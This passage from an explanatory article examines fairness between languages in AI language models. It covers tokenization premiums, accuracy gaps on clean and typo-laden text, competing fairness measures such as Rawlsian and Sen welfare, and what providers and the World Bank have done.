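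Both studies used simulated errors, so the size of the disadvantage for real second-language writers is uncertain. But writing in English evidently does not remove the whole disadvantage, and people who know little English cannot do so.

### What clean scores and averages hide

Companies tend to publish accuracy on clean, translated questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives the scores of four Claude models in 14 languages as a percentage of each model's English score. These are four of the languages:

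| | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On clean text, the gap has almost closed in Fable but not in Haiku, the smallest and cheapest model line. A Yoruba speaker who chooses Haiku to offset the cost of a high token count therefore loses more accuracy than an English speaker who makes the same choice.

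The percentages also understate the gap because the test is multiple-choice. If Haiku's English score were 90% (an invented figure), its Yoruba score would be 78.3%, which is 87% of the English score. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores, the Yoruba score is 82% of the English one. More importantly, a test with clean questions cannot measure a robustness gap. In the opening example, the second person's accuracy was 89% of the English figure on clean text but 84% with ordinary typing.

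An average over languages can hide a large loss in one of them. If typos lower scores by one point in nine languages and by 21 points in a tenth, the average drop is three points. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models in 63 languages, sorted into five groups by how much digital text and other resources each language has. The average score on reasoning tests was 38.2% in the group with the fewest resources and 71.4% in the group with the most. The hardest languages were largely the same across models, so their speakers cannot easily avoid the problem by switching models.

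Clean tests can also exaggerate a gap, because a model may fail a mistranslated question even if it handles the language well. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found translation errors in MGSM, the set of school maths problems that the MulTypo study also used. Correcting these errors and the way answers were scored nearly closed the gap between languages for the strongest models.

A high score on a general-knowledge test may not reflect much skill in the language of the test. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) sorted the mistakes of a large Qwen model on general-knowledge questions. In Bengali and Chinese, more than 96% of the mistakes came from missing knowledge rather than misreading the question. A newer model could therefore improve on such a test by learning more facts, without getting any better at reading Bengali, with or without typos.

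Tests written in each language avoid translation problems, but their scores are harder to compare. On the questions about native proverbs in *ADAGE* (2026), accuracy was 93.0% in Japanese, 70.1% in Arabic and 41.3% in Amharic. Each language had its own questions, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

### What should be equal?

Researchers disagree about what fairness between languages requires. Some want equal token counts, while others want equal prices or equal accuracy, and accuracy can mean performance on clean text or on text with ordinary errors. These goals can favour different models, as three invented ones show:

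| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization premium | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| English: clean text | 90% | 92% | 75% |
| English: ordinary errors | 87% | 89% | 70% |
| Other language: clean text | 78% | 84% | 72% |
| Other language: ordinary errors | 68% | 76% | 67% |

Model A has equal token counts for the two languages. Model C comes closest to equal accuracy and has no robustness gap, since it loses five points in both languages. Yet Model B gives both groups the most correct answers, whether or not the input contains errors, although the second group needs twice as many tokens to get them.

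Differences in token counts are the easiest gap to check, because anyone with the tokenizer can measure them without running the model. They affect price, response time and how much text fits in the context window. *The Hidden Cost of Tokenization* (2026) calls tokenizer design a "first-order concern" for fair multilingual AI. *TokEval* summarises the inequality in a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens for the same content and approaches 1 as the numbers become more unequal.

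Models seem to lose little accuracy when token counts are equal across languages. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* compared models trained with ordinary and fairer tokenizers in 22 languages. Scores rose slightly in 14 languages and fell slightly in six, mostly within the margin of error. But equality can be hard to maintain. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) found that enlarging a fairer tokenizer's vocabulary from 45,000 to 135,000 entries widened the difference in token counts between English and Southeast Asian languages by 36%. The method protects only the worst-served language, so English can still gain more from the extra entries than other languages.

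The main objection is that equal token counts do not necessarily make models equally robust. In TokSuite, the tokenizer with the lowest average premium had the largest robustness gap. Even on clean text, the effect of fertility on reasoning scores varied considerably among the models Uppadhyay and colleagues tested.

A provider could equalize prices without a new tokenizer by dividing its price per token by each language's premium. Users of a language with a premium of 2 would then pay half as much per token. *The Token Tax* calls for fair pricing, and Câmara suggests charging for a licence or a completed task instead of usage. Charging by the character would create a new inequality, because a Chinese text has only about a third as many characters as its English translation. Extra tokens also take computing time, so someone else would have to pay for the discount. A lower price would not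 shorten the delay or let more text fit into the context window.

Accuracy matters more directly to users, but making it equal across languages is not always an improvement. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines fairness as equal loss (prediction error) across languages, so a model that did equally badly in every language would count as perfectly fair.

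Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, emphasise an approach based on the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. This approach favours the model with the highest score in its worst-served language, which is Model B in the example. It avoids rewarding a model for doing badly everywhere. However, a language that nobody tests cannot count as the worst-served, and the approach may favour a small gain for a few speakers over large gains for many.

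Another option combines the average with the Gini coefficient. Uppadhyay and colleagues describe a measure from the economist Amartya Sen:

welfare = average score × (1 − Gini coefficient)

A model that scores 90% in one language and 60% in another has an average of 75% and a Gini coefficient of 0.1, so its welfare on Sen's measure is 67.5. A model that scores 65% in both has a welfare of 65. The first model therefore ranks higher on Sen's measure, but the second ranks higher under the Rawlsian approach, which compares the models' lowest scores.

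Any of these accuracy measures would be closer to what people experience if it used text with ordinary errors instead of clean text. Comparing the accuracy that remains is better than comparing the size of the drop, because a model can have a small drop simply by starting from a low score. Deciding what counts as ordinary is difficult because realistic error rates differ between languages, as Stickland and colleagues found. A fair test would need samples of real typing in each language, including romanized text and text with missing diacritics, and few languages have such samples.

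Despite that difficulty, the accuracy a model retains in its worst-served languages seems the best guide to whether it serves its users fairly. Token counts are still worth publishing alongside it, because they show costs that accuracy tests don't measure.

### What providers and public bodies have done

The World Bank has treated the problem as one of development. Its researchers Solatorio, Vicente and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 1.5 billion people, mostly speakers of languages from lower-middle-income countries, could pay four to six times as much as English speakers to use OpenAI's models. Hindi and Bengali had similar premiums before GPT-4o's tokenizer lowered them. The Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) says that countries must adapt AI tools to local languages, not just import them.

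OpenAI's change of tokenizer is the clearest action a provider has taken. In a comparison Microsoft published, average token counts fell from 2,090 to 655 for Hindi and from 4,775 to 957 for Malayalam. OpenAI has also launched IndQA, which tests models on questions about Indian culture in 12 languages (Das, *OpenAI's IndQA to deepen focus to contextualise Indian languages*).

Anthropic and Google offer tools that count the tokens in a text for Claude and Gemini but have not released the tokenizers, which makes some disparities between languages harder to examine from outside. *The African Language Tax* asks providers to publish their vocabularies, or at least fertility figures for each language. Roy and colleagues also want claims about context windows to include estimates adjusted for language.

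Anthropic advises customers to submit text in its native script instead of romanizing it. This advice is easy to follow for a company that prepares its own documents, but less useful to a service such as the Indian health line, where more than half of the sampled messages were in Latin letters and the people who wrote them were unlikely to have read the advice.
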